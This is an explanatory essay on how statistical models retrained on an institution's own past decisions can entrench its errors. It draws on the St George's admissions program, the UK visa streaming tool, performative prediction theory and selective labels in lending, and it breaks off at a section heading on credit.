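# When models trained on their own past decisions entrench institutional error

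## What a model learns when past decisions are the right answers

Many institutions use statistical models to make or prepare decisions that staff once made alone, such as whom to interview, whom to lend to, and which posts to take down. To build such a model, developers need past cases labeled with the right answers, and often the most readily available labels are the institution's own earlier decisions. The model then reproduces the institution's habits, including its mistakes. If developers build the next version from records that include the model's output, those mistakes can last for years while the model passes every routine check.

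An early case comes from St George's Hospital Medical School in London, which had about twelve applicants for each of its 150 places. Geoffrey Franglen, a member of staff, wrote a computer program to sift the application forms. The school wanted to save work and also hoped to remove inconsistencies between readers. *A blot on the profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), a British Medical Journal editorial that the AI Incident Database reprints, says the program followed a careful analysis of how the admissions staff made their choices. Its makers adjusted it until, by 1979, its results had a 90–95% correlation with the selection panel's gradings. By 1982 the program did all the initial selection.

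The application form had no question about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. Women and applicants from racial minorities had a lower chance of an interview whatever their academic record. Joe Collier, a senior lecturer, discovered this by chance in November 1986 while walking past an office where an administrator was entering applications. Collier (2020), in *A racist episode*, recalls asking the administrator to enter one applicant as a white man, which produced a score of 19, and then as a non-white woman, which produced 37. Low scores led to interviews, so the applicant would have been interviewed as a white man and rejected as a non-white woman.

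Collier and a colleague, Aggrey Burke, wrote to the Commission for Racial Equality, which found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination. As many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have been denied an interview purely because of their sex or origin. A minister told Parliament that the school accepted the allegations as proven and had revised its admissions procedures (Hansard, 1988).

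Some later accounts present the program as machine learning. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, describes the school's old admission files as its training data, but according to Lowry and Macpherson, people fitted the program by hand. Either way, the panel's past judgements were the standard the program had to meet.

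Lowry and Macpherson concluded from the 90–95% figure that the program had added no bias of its own and was "merely reflecting that already in the system". The figure does show that the program reproduced most of the panel's decisions, but it cannot show that those decisions were good, and it does not quite support the editorial's conclusion either. If the figure is read loosely as the share of applicants whom program and panel treated alike, the two could have differed on 100 to 200 of the 2,000 applicants each year. A program that added 60 unjust rejections, 3% of the total, to the choices of a perfectly fair panel would still have matched that panel on 97% of applicants. The same figure is therefore consistent with a program that was less biased than the panel, equally biased or more biased. Collier recalls that a senior committee reviewed the program before the school formally adopted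 it and saw nothing wrong. If the committee judged the program against the panel's own record, it would have found little to object to.

### The terms, and four ways in

The *historical label* of a past case is the answer attached to it in the training data. At St George's, this was the panel's grading. The *ground truth* is the correct answer, whether or not anyone has observed it. At St George's, this was whether the applicant merited an interview. A model's *agreement* is the share of cases on which its answer matches the historical label, and its *accuracy* is the share on which its answer matches the ground truth. *Institutional error* is a systematic difference between an institution's decisions and the ground truth. It doesn't include random mistakes, such as those a tired reader makes.

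*Retraining* means fitting a model again on data gathered while the previous version was in use, then deploying the result. If St George's had refitted its program in 1985 on the interview lists from the previous three years, it would have been using output the program itself had produced. The program could have reached 100% agreement with those lists without getting any better at judging applicants. *Drift toward self-consistency* occurs when a model increasingly agrees with labels it helped to produce, without a matching rise in accuracy.

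Past decisions enter training data in four ways:

- The decision is the label, as when a school fits a program to its panel's gradings.
- The decision settles which outcomes anyone sees, as when a lender learns about repayment only from the people it approved.
- The decision changes the outcome, as when a lender charges a supposedly risky borrower a higher interest rate and the rate itself makes default likelier.
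- The model writes the label, as when developers run a model over unlabelled cases and train the next model on its answers, known as *pseudo-labels*, as if they were correct.

Both lending examples appear in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023), which reviews 24 papers and sorts feedback loops by the part of the decision process that the decision affects. The classification also covers effects on who turns up. A group with low admission rates may stop applying, and a speech recogniser that works badly for non-native speakers may lose them as users, after which nearly all its new data comes from native speakers. The loop behind the lender's blind spot does not exist if every case enters the training data with its outcome, whichever way the lender decided. In the paper's analysis, feedback can perpetuate, reinforce or reduce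 a bias.

### Why the better model can lose

Take an institution that makes yes-or-no decisions and gets 90% of them right. Only the reader knows the 90%; the institution has its files and nothing else. Its developers compare two candidate models. Model A reproduces the institution's decision 98% of the time and slips at random on the rest. Model B is right 95% of the time, and its errors have nothing to do with the institution's. Over 1,000 cases the counts come out like this:

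| | Right, where the institution was right (900 cases) | Right, where the institution was wrong (100 cases) | Right in total | Agrees with the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 882 | 2 | 884 | 980 |
| Model B | 855 | 95 | 950 | 860 |

Model A is right on 88.4% of cases, which is worse than the institution it imitates, because it gets 18 cases wrong that the institution got right and corrects only two of the institution's errors. Model B halves the institution's error rate but agrees with the record on only 86% of cases. Of its 140 departures from the record, 95 are corrections. A test of agreement counts those corrections as mistakes, so developers who choose the model with the higher agreement will choose A.

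This comparison assumes that B's errors are independent of the institution's, but real models and officials may well be fooled by the same forged bank statement. Even if all 50 of B's errors fell on cases that the institution also got wrong, the test would still rank A higher, because B would agree with the record on 950 cases, 30 fewer than A.

Agreement with the record is a useful measure of a model only up to the institution's own accuracy. If *h* is the institution's accuracy and *a* is a model's agreement with the record, then with two possible answers the model's accuracy can be at most 1 − |*a* − *h*|. A perfect model would agree with the institution exactly as often as the institution is right, which is *h*. Any model that agrees more often must be repeating the institution's errors on at least *a* − *h* of all cases. In the example *h* is 0.90, so a model with 50% agreement can be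 right on no more than 60% of cases, and the developers can safely reject it. Model A, at 98% agreement, can be right on no more than 92%. Agreement therefore helps developers reject bad models but misleads them when they compare good ones. The change happens at *h*, which the record doesn't contain.

If the institution deploys A and retrains on A's decisions, with the same 2% of random slips, agreement is again 98% but accuracy falls to 86.9%.

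### Two worlds with the same record

A more sophisticated statistic than agreement would not solve this if it used only the record of past decisions. Suppose that 1,000 people apply to a school, 100 with foreign surnames. The panel interviews 15 of those 100 and 235 of the other 900, or about 26%. The record would be the same whether exactly those 15 merited an interview and the panel made no mistakes, or 26 of the 100 merited one and the panel turned 11 of them away because of their names.

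The forms, gradings and decisions are identical in both worlds, so any statistic calculated from them is too, including agreement, a model's score on cases the developers held back, and the spread of opinion among panel members. But accuracy differs. A model that reproduces every panel decision is right on 100% of applicants in the first world. In the second, it is right on 98.9% of all applicants and only 89% of those with foreign surnames.

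Telling the worlds apart requires evidence or an assumption from outside the record. The evidence could be the later exam results of students whom the school admitted by lot, and the assumption could be that merit is spread evenly across surnames. The gap between 15% and 26% is visible in the files and ought to prompt questions, but its explanation is not in them.

Cruder figures can suggest the opposite of the truth. St George's had a better record on race than most London medical schools. There, 12% of students had non-European-sounding names, compared with 5% at the Westminster Medical School. Lowry and Macpherson noted that such a percentage is not very informative without the proportion among applicants, which nobody could obtain at the time.

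Collier's test in the administrator's office is only an apparent counterexample, because it relied on more than a file of past decisions. He had the running program, and he applied an outside rule, backed by law, that sex and race must make no difference to who gets an interview. He changed two entries, left the rest alone and watched the score change. This showed that the program discriminated, without his following up a single applicant, but the figures of 19 and 37 could not show how many good doctors the school had turned away.

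### The recorded proxy and the intended target

Developers often train a model on a recorded proxy for the outcome they want to predict, rather than on the past decision itself. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses *Y\** for the outcome that decision-makers care about, which nobody observes directly, and *Y* for the proxy that the model predicts instead. The cost of care is a proxy for medical need, supervisors' reviews for job performance, loan default for creditworthiness, and re-arrest for reoffending.

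Measuring *Y\** through *Y* introduces errors of its own, and Guerdan and colleagues represent this step in a causal diagram, a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects. In their diagram, the decision can affect both *Y\** and *Y*. For example, enrolling a patient in a treatment programme can improve the patient's health and raise the cost of care at the same time, so a model that uses cost as a measure of need would count the successful treatment as a decline in health. They argue that tasks in which the decision affects the target are open to more kinds of bias than tasks in which it does not.

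The same diagram also shows a reason to use historical decisions as labels. People deciding a case can use information the model never receives, such as a bedside test result or something a caller told a social worker. So when a model disagrees with the record, the human may have been right for reasons outside the data. Model B's 95 corrections in the example above count as corrections only because the example includes the true answers.

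This problem arises in a current dispute over criminal justice programs such as COMPAS, which scores US defendants on their risk of reoffending. Many critics of fairness constraints on such programs argue that the constraints reduce accuracy. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, reply that this accuracy is measured against re-arrest data, and that reliable data exists only on who gets arrested, not on who commits crimes. In the terms used here, the critics have measured agreement. A constraint that worsens the match with arrests might improve the match with offending. That reply needs an outside assumption too, that racial gaps in arrests overstate any gaps in offending, and the case for fairness constraints is as strong as the evidence for that assumption. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also report that regression models of the COMPAS type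 enlarged the racial bias already present in the dataset, which would mean that these models do more than reflect existing bias even before any retraining.

### A closed loop: the visa-streaming tool

St George's fitted its program to human gradings. The UK Home Office ran a system in which refusals encouraged by its earlier ratings could count as grounds for its next ones.

UK Visas and Immigration, the part of the Home Office that decides visa applications, began rolling out its "streaming tool" in 2015. *An inspection of entry clearance processing operations in Croydon and Istanbul*, a 2017 report by the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, gives the fullest official description. The tool used a series of yes-or-no questions to rate each application green, amber or red, and an officer then decided the application. Managers told the inspectors that the tool drew on data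 about known abuses, such as breaches of visa conditions. But a red rating meant, among other things, that an application appeared more likely to be refused, so the tool was partly predicting the department's own decisions. Staff regularly updated the tool using intelligence and feedback from the officers who made those decisions.

The Home Office kept a list of nationalities for closer scrutiny, and an applicant from one of them automatically received a red rating, according to the UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review* (2020). Refusals could put a nationality on such a list. Under the UK Government's *Equality (Transit Visa, Entry Clearance, etc) Authorisation 2011*, a minister could list a nationality on statistical grounds if, in at least one of the preceding three months, its visa refusals, adverse decisions and breaches of immigration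 law together exceeded both 150 in total and 50 for every 1,000 people admitted.

A refusal counts twice in that formula, because it adds one adverse event and removes one person from those admitted. Suppose 4,000 people of one nationality apply in a month. In early 2017, officers in Croydon refused 3.64% of green visit-visa applications. At that rate, they would refuse about 146 of the 4,000, or 38 for every 1,000 admitted, and the nationality would stay off the list. Officers refused 51.41% of red applications. At that rate, they would refuse about 2,056, more than one for every person admitted, and the nationality would go on the list even if nobody overstayed. The refused applicants can't prove the rating wrong, because they never get the chance to go home on time.

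The calculation combines a rule from 2011 with refusal rates from 2017, and the official record between those dates is incomplete. A new authorisation replaced the old one in February 2015, with a quarterly review of the list, according to a ministerial statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2015). The evidence that refusals still counted under the new rules is second-hand. The UK Human Rights Blog includes refusals among the "adverse events" that could place a nationality on the list. Actuaries Digital's *Beware the algorithmic feedback loop*, drawing on a book by Jack Maxwell and Joe Tomlinson, describes a second route, in which updates to the model itself treated negative decisions as breaches. Outsiders could not check the list because the Home Office kept it secret. In *Home Office v Information Commissioner*, the First-tier Tribunal had upheld that secrecy for the lists under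 the 2011 rules.

For the loop to do harm, a red rating must also make refusal more likely than the application deserves. The inspectors thought there was a risk of this. Croydon expected officers to decide 75 green applications a day but only 25 red ones, and local managers had no specific duty to review a decision that matched its colour, so checking concentrated on decisions that disagreed with the tool. When inspectors disputed particular decisions, managers appeared to cite the rating in their defence. In *HO Response Entry Clearance Operations Croydon and Istanbul*, the Home Office rejected the conclusion that streaming determined how officers decided. Nearly half of all red applications still succeeded, which gives its objection some support. The gap between refusal rates of 51% and 4% is consistent both with a tool that was good at spotting weak applications and with officers who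 relied on the colours.

In 2020 the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, and Foxglove, a digital rights group, brought a legal challenge against the Home Office's visa tool. They argued that it discriminated by race and that its feedback made it irrational, since it rated applications as risky because it had done so before. On 3 August government lawyers wrote that the department would stop using the tool while it redesigned the process, but denied that the tool was discriminatory. The department stopped using it that week, before any court had ruled on the feedback argument. Foxglove wrote in *Home Office says it will abandon its racist visa algorithm* that universities and charities had told it they no longer tried to bring in colleagues from certain countries. If that was widespread, the tool was also changing who applied.

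*An inspection of visit visa operations* (Neal, 2023) describes what came next. At first, staff sorted applications by hand using four personal attributes, including recent travel and the cost of the trip relative to income, but not nationality. The nationality list returned in October 2021, and a partly automated successor, the Complexity Application Routing Solution, followed in November. The Home Office maintains that this system only routes applications by complexity and does not decide them, a position that the Chief Inspector's *An inspection of overstayers* still records in 2025. Neal's inspectors found that officers were, overall, deciding cases on their individual merits. Two kinds of statistics can now put a nationality on the list. One is the number of its nationals who have claimed asylum in the UK, which does not depend on visa officers' decisions. The other is its rate of refusals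 under two specified paragraphs of the Immigration Rules, which still depends on the department's own decisions.

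## How repeated retraining settles, and on what

With the visa tool, ratings influenced refusals, and refusals could influence the next ratings. Mathematics can describe what such a loop does after many rounds, and economists raised a version of the question long before machine learning. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern argued that published economic forecasts invalidate themselves, because people react to them and so change the economy. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, answered that a published forecast can still come true. The survey *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) retells the argument. Suppose a pollster publishes a candidate's expected vote share, and the actual share depends on the published one. If publishing 0% would produce a result above 0%, and publishing 100% would produce a result below 100%, then some figure in between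 will match the result it produces, provided the result never jumps as the published figure changes.

That forecast would be right, but partly because the pollster published it. Without the poll, the candidate might have received a quite different share of the vote.

### Stable models and optimal models

In *performative prediction*, deploying a model changes the data on which developers later train and judge it. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021) formalized this for machine learning in *Performative Prediction*, first published in 2020. Their central device is the *distribution map*, D(θ), which gives the data that would result from using a model with parameters θ. Ordinary machine learning assumes that D(θ) is the same for every θ. Their map does not depend on earlier deployments, so a given model produces the same data whenever an institution deploys it.

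Each round of retraining picks the model with the lowest average loss on the data that the previous model induced. Loss measures how wrong a model's predictions are. The paper calls this process *repeated risk minimization*. A model is *performatively stable* if retraining on the data it produces would leave it unchanged. It is *performatively optimal* if no other model would have a lower average loss when each is measured on the data it would itself produce.

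The paper uses a biased coin to distinguish the stable model from the optimal one. Each toss comes with a feature X, which is either +1 or −1, and the chance of heads is ½ + μX + εθX. The term μX is a bias that exists whatever anyone predicts, and εθX is the effect of the prediction. The model predicts a chance of ½ + θX, and its loss is the squared error. If developers retrain on data from a model with parameter θ, the best-fitting new parameter is μ + εθ. The stable model has θ = μ/(1 − ε), which retraining does not change. The optimal model has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε).

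With μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.3, the numbers for tosses with X = +1 are:

| Model | θ | Predicted chance of heads | Actual chance once deployed | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted before any deployment | 0.100 | 60.0% | 63.0% | 0.2340 |
| Stable | 0.143 | 64.3% | 64.3% | 0.2296 |
| Optimal | 0.250 | 75.0% | 67.5% | 0.2250 |

The stable model's prediction matches the coin's actual chance of heads. The optimal model's prediction is 7.5 points too high, yet it has the lowest error, because predicting a higher chance of heads makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call reducing error in this way *steering*, as opposed to *learning*. Both predictions differ from the 60% chance of heads that the coin would have if nobody predicted anything.

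Developers can check whether a model is stable by refitting it on data they already have and seeing whether it changes. Optimality is much harder to check. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) explains that this requires knowing how every other model would perform on the data it would produce if deployed, and the institution has never deployed those models.

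### The condition for convergence

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable model, from any starting point, if sensitivity times smoothness divided by strong convexity is below 1, or εβ/γ < 1. The terms mean the following:

- *Sensitivity* (ε) limits how far the data can move when the model moves. If two models' parameters differ by some distance, their data distributions differ by at most ε times that distance. The gap between distributions is the "earth mover's distance", the least work needed to reshape one heap of data into the other.
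- *Smoothness* (β) limits how much the pull of the data on the parameters, the gradient of the loss, can change when a data point changes. The theorem also needs the gradient to change smoothly as the parameters change.
- *Strong convexity* (γ) is the minimum curvature of the loss around its lowest point. A steep-sided bowl holds the best parameters in place, while in a shallow one a slight tilt moves the lowest point a long way.

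If two models differ by a distance *d*, their data differ by at most ε*d*, the gradients by at most βε*d*, and the retrained models by at most βε*d*/γ. When βε/γ is below 1, each round of retraining brings any two starting models closer together, so they converge to the same stable model. If βε/γ is 0.5, ten rounds shrink the distance to that model about a thousandfold.

Feedback that works against the prediction can also satisfy the condition. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which forecasts of a long trip keep drivers off a road and so shorten the trip. Suppose rain would add 12 minutes, but each minute of forecast delay removes half a minute of real delay. Starting from a forecast of 12, retraining gives 6, 9 and 7.5, and approaches 8. A forecast of 8 extra minutes removes 4 of the 12, leaving the 8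 that were forecast. In this example the stable model is also the optimal one.

If the condition fails, retraining may never settle. Perdomo and colleagues describe a case where the outcome is always 0 when the model's prediction is ½ or more, and always 1 when it is less. Retraining then alternates between predicting 1 and 0 forever, and no stable model exists. If the loss has no curvature, the parameters can swing between 1 and −1 no matter how weak the feedback is.

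Such jumps are common, because institutions often act on a cutoff. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) describes Wisconsin public schools, which step in when a pupil's predicted probability of graduating falls below a cutoff, so the pupil's actual chance of graduating jumps at that point. The Home Office's 2011 rule for listing nationalities also had a cutoff. A follow-up paper, *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026), calls the assumption of weak, smooth influence "patently false in practice". The theorem is best read as describing mild feedback, and an institution would have to show that its own feedback is mild before relying on it.

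### Self-confirming is not the same as correct

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data an institution sees there gives it no reason to doubt its model. A stable model can still be good. Perdomo and colleagues proved that if the loss is strongly convex and does not change too abruptly with the data, stable and optimal models lie close together when sensitivity is low. But convergence alone does not guarantee a good model. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) discusses an example in which εβ/γ lies between ½ and 1, so retraining converges. The model it converges to has the highest performative risk, meaning the highest loss on the data that results from deploying it.

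Passing a calibration test does not rule this out. A model is calibrated if, among the cases to which it gives a 70% chance, the event happens 70% of the time. It is *multicalibrated* if this also holds within every subgroup on a chosen list. Perdomo (2025) proved in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that a model can pass every such test on the outcomes it brings about and still explain none of the variation in them. Suppose each pupil's chance of graduating from a school becomes whatever the model predicts. A model that gives every pupil 50% is calibrated in every subgroup, because half of each graduates, but it does not help identify who will graduate. A model that gives every pupil 100% would also be calibrated, and it would make no errors because everyone would graduate.

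In these examples the predictions change what really happens. With institutional error, they often change only the recorded label, while the ground truth stays fixed. A patient has the same disease whatever diagnosis a doctor enters after reading the model's suggestion. The mathematics of retraining is the same in both cases because it deals only with labels. But a match between predictions and labels in the school means that the model predicts pupils' real results, while in the clinic it may mean only that the model predicts what doctors write in their notes.

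### Hardt's stable signal

Convergence theorems for weak feedback leave open what happens when a model strongly influences its own labels. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, answers this for a simple family of cases. Suppose the average label for a case is

*a·q* + *b·f*

where *f* is the deployed model's score for the case, and *q* is the *stable signal*, the part of the label that does not depend on the model. The weight *a* (no longer the agreement rate of the earlier formula) is the strength of that signal. The *feedback strength*, *b*, is how far the next round's labels move when the deployed score moves by one unit. Hardt's example is a video platform, where *q* might be a video's quality and *f* its predicted watch time. The platform promotes videos with a high *f*, so people watch them for longer.

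With squared loss, the best prediction for any kind of case is the average of its labels. Retraining therefore gives

*f*(next) = *a·q* + *b·f*

The score stops changing when *f* equals *a·q*/(1 − *b*), and each round multiplies the remaining distance to that value by *b*. If *b* is between −1 and 1, the distance shrinks toward zero and the starting score stops mattering. If *b* is 1 and *a·q* is positive, the score rises by the same amount each round and never settles. If *b* is above 1, the distance grows every round.

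This result holds even if the model changes how often each kind of case appears, because the average label for each kind stays the same. But every kind must keep appearing with its label, and a lender that never learns whether rejected applicants would have repaid cannot ensure this.

Developers can limit the effect of strong feedback with *regularization*, a penalty on large scores that is usually added to keep a model from fitting noise in its training data. With a penalty of δ times the squared score, the update becomes (*a·q* + *b·f*)/(1 + δ), which converges whenever 1 + δ is larger than the absolute value of *b*. For example, two videos might have quality 10 and 5, with *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 1.5. The first model underrates the better video at 2 and overrates the worse one at 6.

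| Round | Better video, no penalty | Worse video, no penalty | Better video, δ = 1 | Worse video, δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| 1 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 2.50 | 5.00 |
| 2 | 9.5 | 16.0 | 2.88 | 4.25 |
| 3 | 16.3 | 25.0 | 3.16 | 3.69 |
| 4 | 26.4 | 38.5 | 3.37 | 3.27 |

Without the penalty, the scores grow without limit and the worse video stays ahead permanently. With it, the better video overtakes in the fourth round, and the scores approach 4 and 2. These are in the same order and proportion as the quality scores of 10 and 5, though they don't equal them or predict how long anyone will watch. Every score approaches the same positive multiple of its *q*, here 0.4, so the order stays the same. Hardt concludes that retraining preserves rankings but not absolute values.

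*Normalization* is an alternative when only the ranking matters. After each round, developers rescale all the scores to a fixed overall size, which stops strong feedback from inflating them without changing their proportions. Hardt proves that the scores then align with the stable signal for any positive *b*, unless they start exactly opposed to it. Each round cuts a measure of the remaining misalignment to at most *b*/(*a* + *b*) of its previous value.

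Retraining can settle slowly. Hardt closes with the example of a click that depends 90% on the platform's ranking and 10% on the item's quality. Retraining eventually settles on quality, but each round is guaranteed only to shrink the misalignment to 0.9 times its previous size, so cutting it to a tenth could take 22 rounds. In their follow-up, Farina and Perdomo suppose that a large platform deploys a new model a few dozen times a year. At that rate, 22 rounds would take less than a year, but an agency that retrained annually might need two decades.

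The ranking result also assumes that feedback is equally strong for every case, and Hardt notes that it can fail otherwise. With *a* still at 0.2 and without the penalty, an item of quality 10 with a *b* of 0.5 settles at a score of 4, while an item of quality 8 with a *b* of 0.8 settles at 8. The lower-quality item scores higher because its audience responds more to promotion.

### A lasting human bias survives

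In Hardt's examples, the stable signal is something worth finding, such as the quality of a video. But the proof requires only that the signal stay the same while the model changes, not that it be true or fair. A prejudice that staff held before the model was introduced, and still hold, therefore also qualifies.

Suppose an agency asks reviewers to estimate the risk posed by a certain type of applicant. The true risk is 0.30, but unaided reviewers would say 0.40. Once the agency shows them a model's score, *f*, they give their own judgement a weight of 0.4 and the score a weight of 0.6, so the average label is 0.4 × 0.40 + 0.6*f*, or 0.16 + 0.6*f*. If the first model gives an inflated score of 0.60, retraining on these labels produces 0.52, then 0.472, then 0.443, and the score approaches 0.40. It never reaches the true risk of 0.30, because the labels depend only on the reviewers' own judgement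 and the previous model's score.

One inference, which is not Hardt's own claim, is that retraining can remove a model's initial error and still keep the institution's. If the first model scores these applicants at 0.60, retraining is an improvement, since the error falls from 0.30 towards 0.10. But suppose the agency had started with a perfect model, which scored them at 0.30. The reviewers' labels would average 0.34, so the next model would score them at 0.34, and the ones after it at 0.364 and 0.378. The model would drift toward self-consistency, with the gap between score and average label narrowing from 0.04 to 0.024 to 0.014 over successive deployments while the scores moved further from the truth.

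If reviewers always approve the score as it is, *a* is 0 and *b* is 1. The model's average label then matches its score from the first day, so a model that starts at 0.60 stays at 0.60, and a model that starts at any other score stays there too.

Regularization does not correct the bias. In this example, a penalty of δ = 0.133 would bring the score to the true risk of 0.30, but only someone who already knew that risk could choose the right penalty. Relying on the ranking alone does not help either. If the reviewers rate one group at 0.40 when its true risk is 0.30, and correctly rate a second group at 0.35, retraining keeps the first group ranked above the second.

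The example treats the reviewers' unaided judgement as fixed, but experience with a model might sharpen or dull it. Sühr, Samadi and Farronato (2024), in *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration*, allow for either. They compare the quality of a model's answers with that of the answers people give after seeing them. If people improve on the model's answers and developers train the next version on the improved ones, quality rises each round until people have nothing more to add, but if people make the answers worse, quality falls. Quality can settle at one of several stable points, some far below the best possible.

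To test whether people improve a model's suggestions or make them worse, the researchers gave 1,408 participants ten "knapsack" problems each, which involve choosing the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. A computer can find the best set, so the correct answer is known. At many levels of model quality, people improved on the model's suggestion, though some submitted worse answers than the one they were shown. Paying for performance made no detectable difference. The researchers estimate from these responses that repeated retraining would settle at about 92% of the maximum value.

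That figure is encouraging, but it is extrapolated from single encounters with a model, and the task is favorable because anyone packing a knapsack can add up two totals and keep the larger. An officer judging a visa application has no total to check. Sühr and colleagues similarly argue that a company that does not pay to measure the ground truth cannot tell whether its successive models are improving or getting steadily worse.

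### Runaway amplification or a return to the signal

Hardt presents the stable-signal theorem as an answer to the fears that feedback loops amplify whatever a model starts with and that models trained on their own output decay. The theorem and the fears rest on different assumptions, so both can be right.

The theorem requires some part of every label to be independent of the model. If reviewers defer completely, that part is zero and the initial error is permanent. The theorem also requires labels from every kind of case, whereas policing records come mainly from places where officers were sent, and an urn model of policing produces runaway concentration. Strong feedback requires a penalty or rescaling, and the table above shows what can happen without either. The best prediction must also be a linear function of the deployed score, which a cutoff violates. The basic version further assumes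 a signal that doesn't change and enough data to measure each average exactly. If the signal drifts, the effect of the starting point still fades under the same limit on feedback, but retraining may have no fixed point to settle on.

Retraining can converge and still amplify differences. When *b* is 0.9 and *a* is 1, scores settle at ten times the stable signal, so a small initial difference between two groups becomes large and lasting. The reviewers avoided this only because their two weights add up to 1, which makes their labels an average of their own view and the model's. No such limit applies when a poor score raises a borrower's interest rate, because the higher rate adds to the original risk.

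Whether an institution should be optimistic or alarmed depends largely on facts it could investigate, such as the size of *b*, which Hardt shows how to estimate from successive models. But it cannot learn whether *q* is true by retraining, however many rounds it runs.

### Stability under any feedback

Farina and Perdomo remove almost all the assumptions about how people respond. Their result concerns *online learning*, in which a model updates continually as data arrives. An algorithm's *regret* is its total loss over time minus the total loss of the best single model chosen in hindsight. An algorithm is *no-regret* if its average regret per round falls to zero, even if an opponent chooses the data after seeing each model. When the loss is convex, many standard methods, including a common form of gradient descent, have this property.

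They proved that if an institution runs such an algorithm for *T* rounds, then picks one of the *T* models at random for each prediction, the mixture is stable to within the average regret per round. This holds for any distribution map, including one with jumps. The proof works because an algorithm that can cope with data an opponent chooses to hurt it can also cope with data that people generate in response to it.

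In the case that oscillated between 1 and 0, suppose developers fit each new model to all the data so far instead of only the latest batch. Starting from 1, the predictions now run 0, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5, 0.4, 0.5 and gather around ½, the optimal prediction. No single model is stable even now, but a random mixture of these models nearly is. Randomizing also avoids a computational obstacle. Farina and Perdomo report that when influence is strong, finding a single stable model is "PPAD-hard" even if one exists, which means that no efficient general method is known.

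The original method may need a great many deployments. In the follow-up, Farina and Perdomo reduce the number to roughly *d* × log(1/ε), where *d* is the number of parameters and ε is now the permitted shortfall from stability. They also prove that no method can do much better when ε is small. Ignoring constants, a scorecard with 20 parameters and an ε of 0.01 would still need on the order of a hundred deployments. The guarantee also requires the loss to be convex, which it generally isn't for modern neural networks. The follow-up gives a non-convex example in which every mixture misses stability by at least ¼.

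Even where the guarantee applies, it covers only the data that the models helped to produce, and Farina and Perdomo acknowledge that in the worst cases stable solutions have the highest possible performative risk. Regret is also measured only against that data. When reviewers approve every score, a model that always gives a score of 0.60 receives labels that average 0.60, and no other fixed score would fit them better. Its expected regret is zero in every round, although the true risk is 0.30.

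## Credit: outcomes are seen only for approved applicants

Hardt's result requires labels from every kind of case, which ordinary lending does not supply. A model scores each applicant's chance of repaying, and the lender approves those who score above a threshold. Over months or years, the approved borrowers repay or default, and developers refit the model on the results. Rejected applicants never enter the new data because they have no loan to repay. Statisticians call outcomes *selective labels* when an institution sees them only for cases it decided one way. Courts face the same problem with bail, since a judge can learn whether defendants reoffend before trial only by releasing them.

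Suppose a lender approves anyone whose predicted chance of repayment is at least 80%. Salaried and self-employed applicants both repay 90% of the time, but the model predicts 90% for the salaried and 60% for the self-employed. The lender approves 700 salaried applicants, and 630 repay, exactly as predicted. It rejects 300 self-employed applicants, 270 of whom would have repaid. The new data contain no self-employed borrowers, so refitting the model cannot correct the 60% estimate, and every check the lender runs on its own loans shows no error.

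An error in the other direction would not last. If the self-employed repaid 60% of the time and the model predicted 90%, the lender would approve all 300, see 120 defaults and lower their score at the next refit. Those defaults would cost the lender money but reveal the error, whereas rejecting people who would have repaid produces no evidence of the mistake. Bad luck can be enough to start a wrong rejection. If a new lender tries ten self-employed borrowers whose true repayment rate is 90%, there is a 7% chance that three or more default. A model that relied on those ten loans alone would then put the group's repayment rate at 70% or less, and the lender would stop lending to them.

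Real loan archives have gaps of this kind. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses 390,644 applications made in 2012 to LendingClub, a US online lending platform. LendingClub issued 53,367 loans, of which 8,644 defaulted. It issued none on the 180,903 applications with a credit score below 660, which made up 46% of the total, so the archive is consistent with any default rate among those applicants. Issued loans and rejected applications are also hard to compare, because the credit department may have reduced the amount on an issued loan, while a rejected file shows the full amount requested.

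### Recorded and unrecorded reasons

How much a lender can infer about rejected applicants depends on why it rejected them. If it always follows its scorecard and stores every input, its records contain everything that determined each decision. Although the rejections are deliberate, statisticians call the missing repayment outcomes *missing at random*, meaning that among applicants with the same recorded details, approval does not depend on whether they would repay.

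When the reasons for rejection are not on file and are related to repayment, the labels are *missing not at random*. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, give the example of staff who reject an applicant with a good score because of a County Court Judgment (a British court order over a debt), which the scorecard does not include. Suppose 100 applicants have identical files, but 20 have such a judgment. Half of those 20 would default, as would 10% of the other 80. An officer rejects the 20, so the lender sees eight defaults among 80 loans and the model learns a risk of 10%, although the true risk for that file is 18%. If the lender later removes the officer, it will approve all 100, expect ten defaults and get 18.

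Rejections are easier to deal with when the lender recorded its reasons for them. But if it used a strict cutoff, no approved borrower's details match those of a rejected applicant, so the lender has to assume that the pattern among approved borrowers also holds for rejected applicants.

When approval depended on reasons that were not recorded, statisticians sometimes look for a *shadow variable*, a characteristic that predicts repayment but had no influence of its own on approval. Bücker (2026), in *The price of a weak shadow variable*, reanalyzed a published credit-scoring study and a second, much larger application, and found no usable shadow variable in either. Bücker argues that this was bound to happen, because a lender that selects applicants by their predicted repayment will use any characteristic that helps to predict it.

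### A population in which everyone repays

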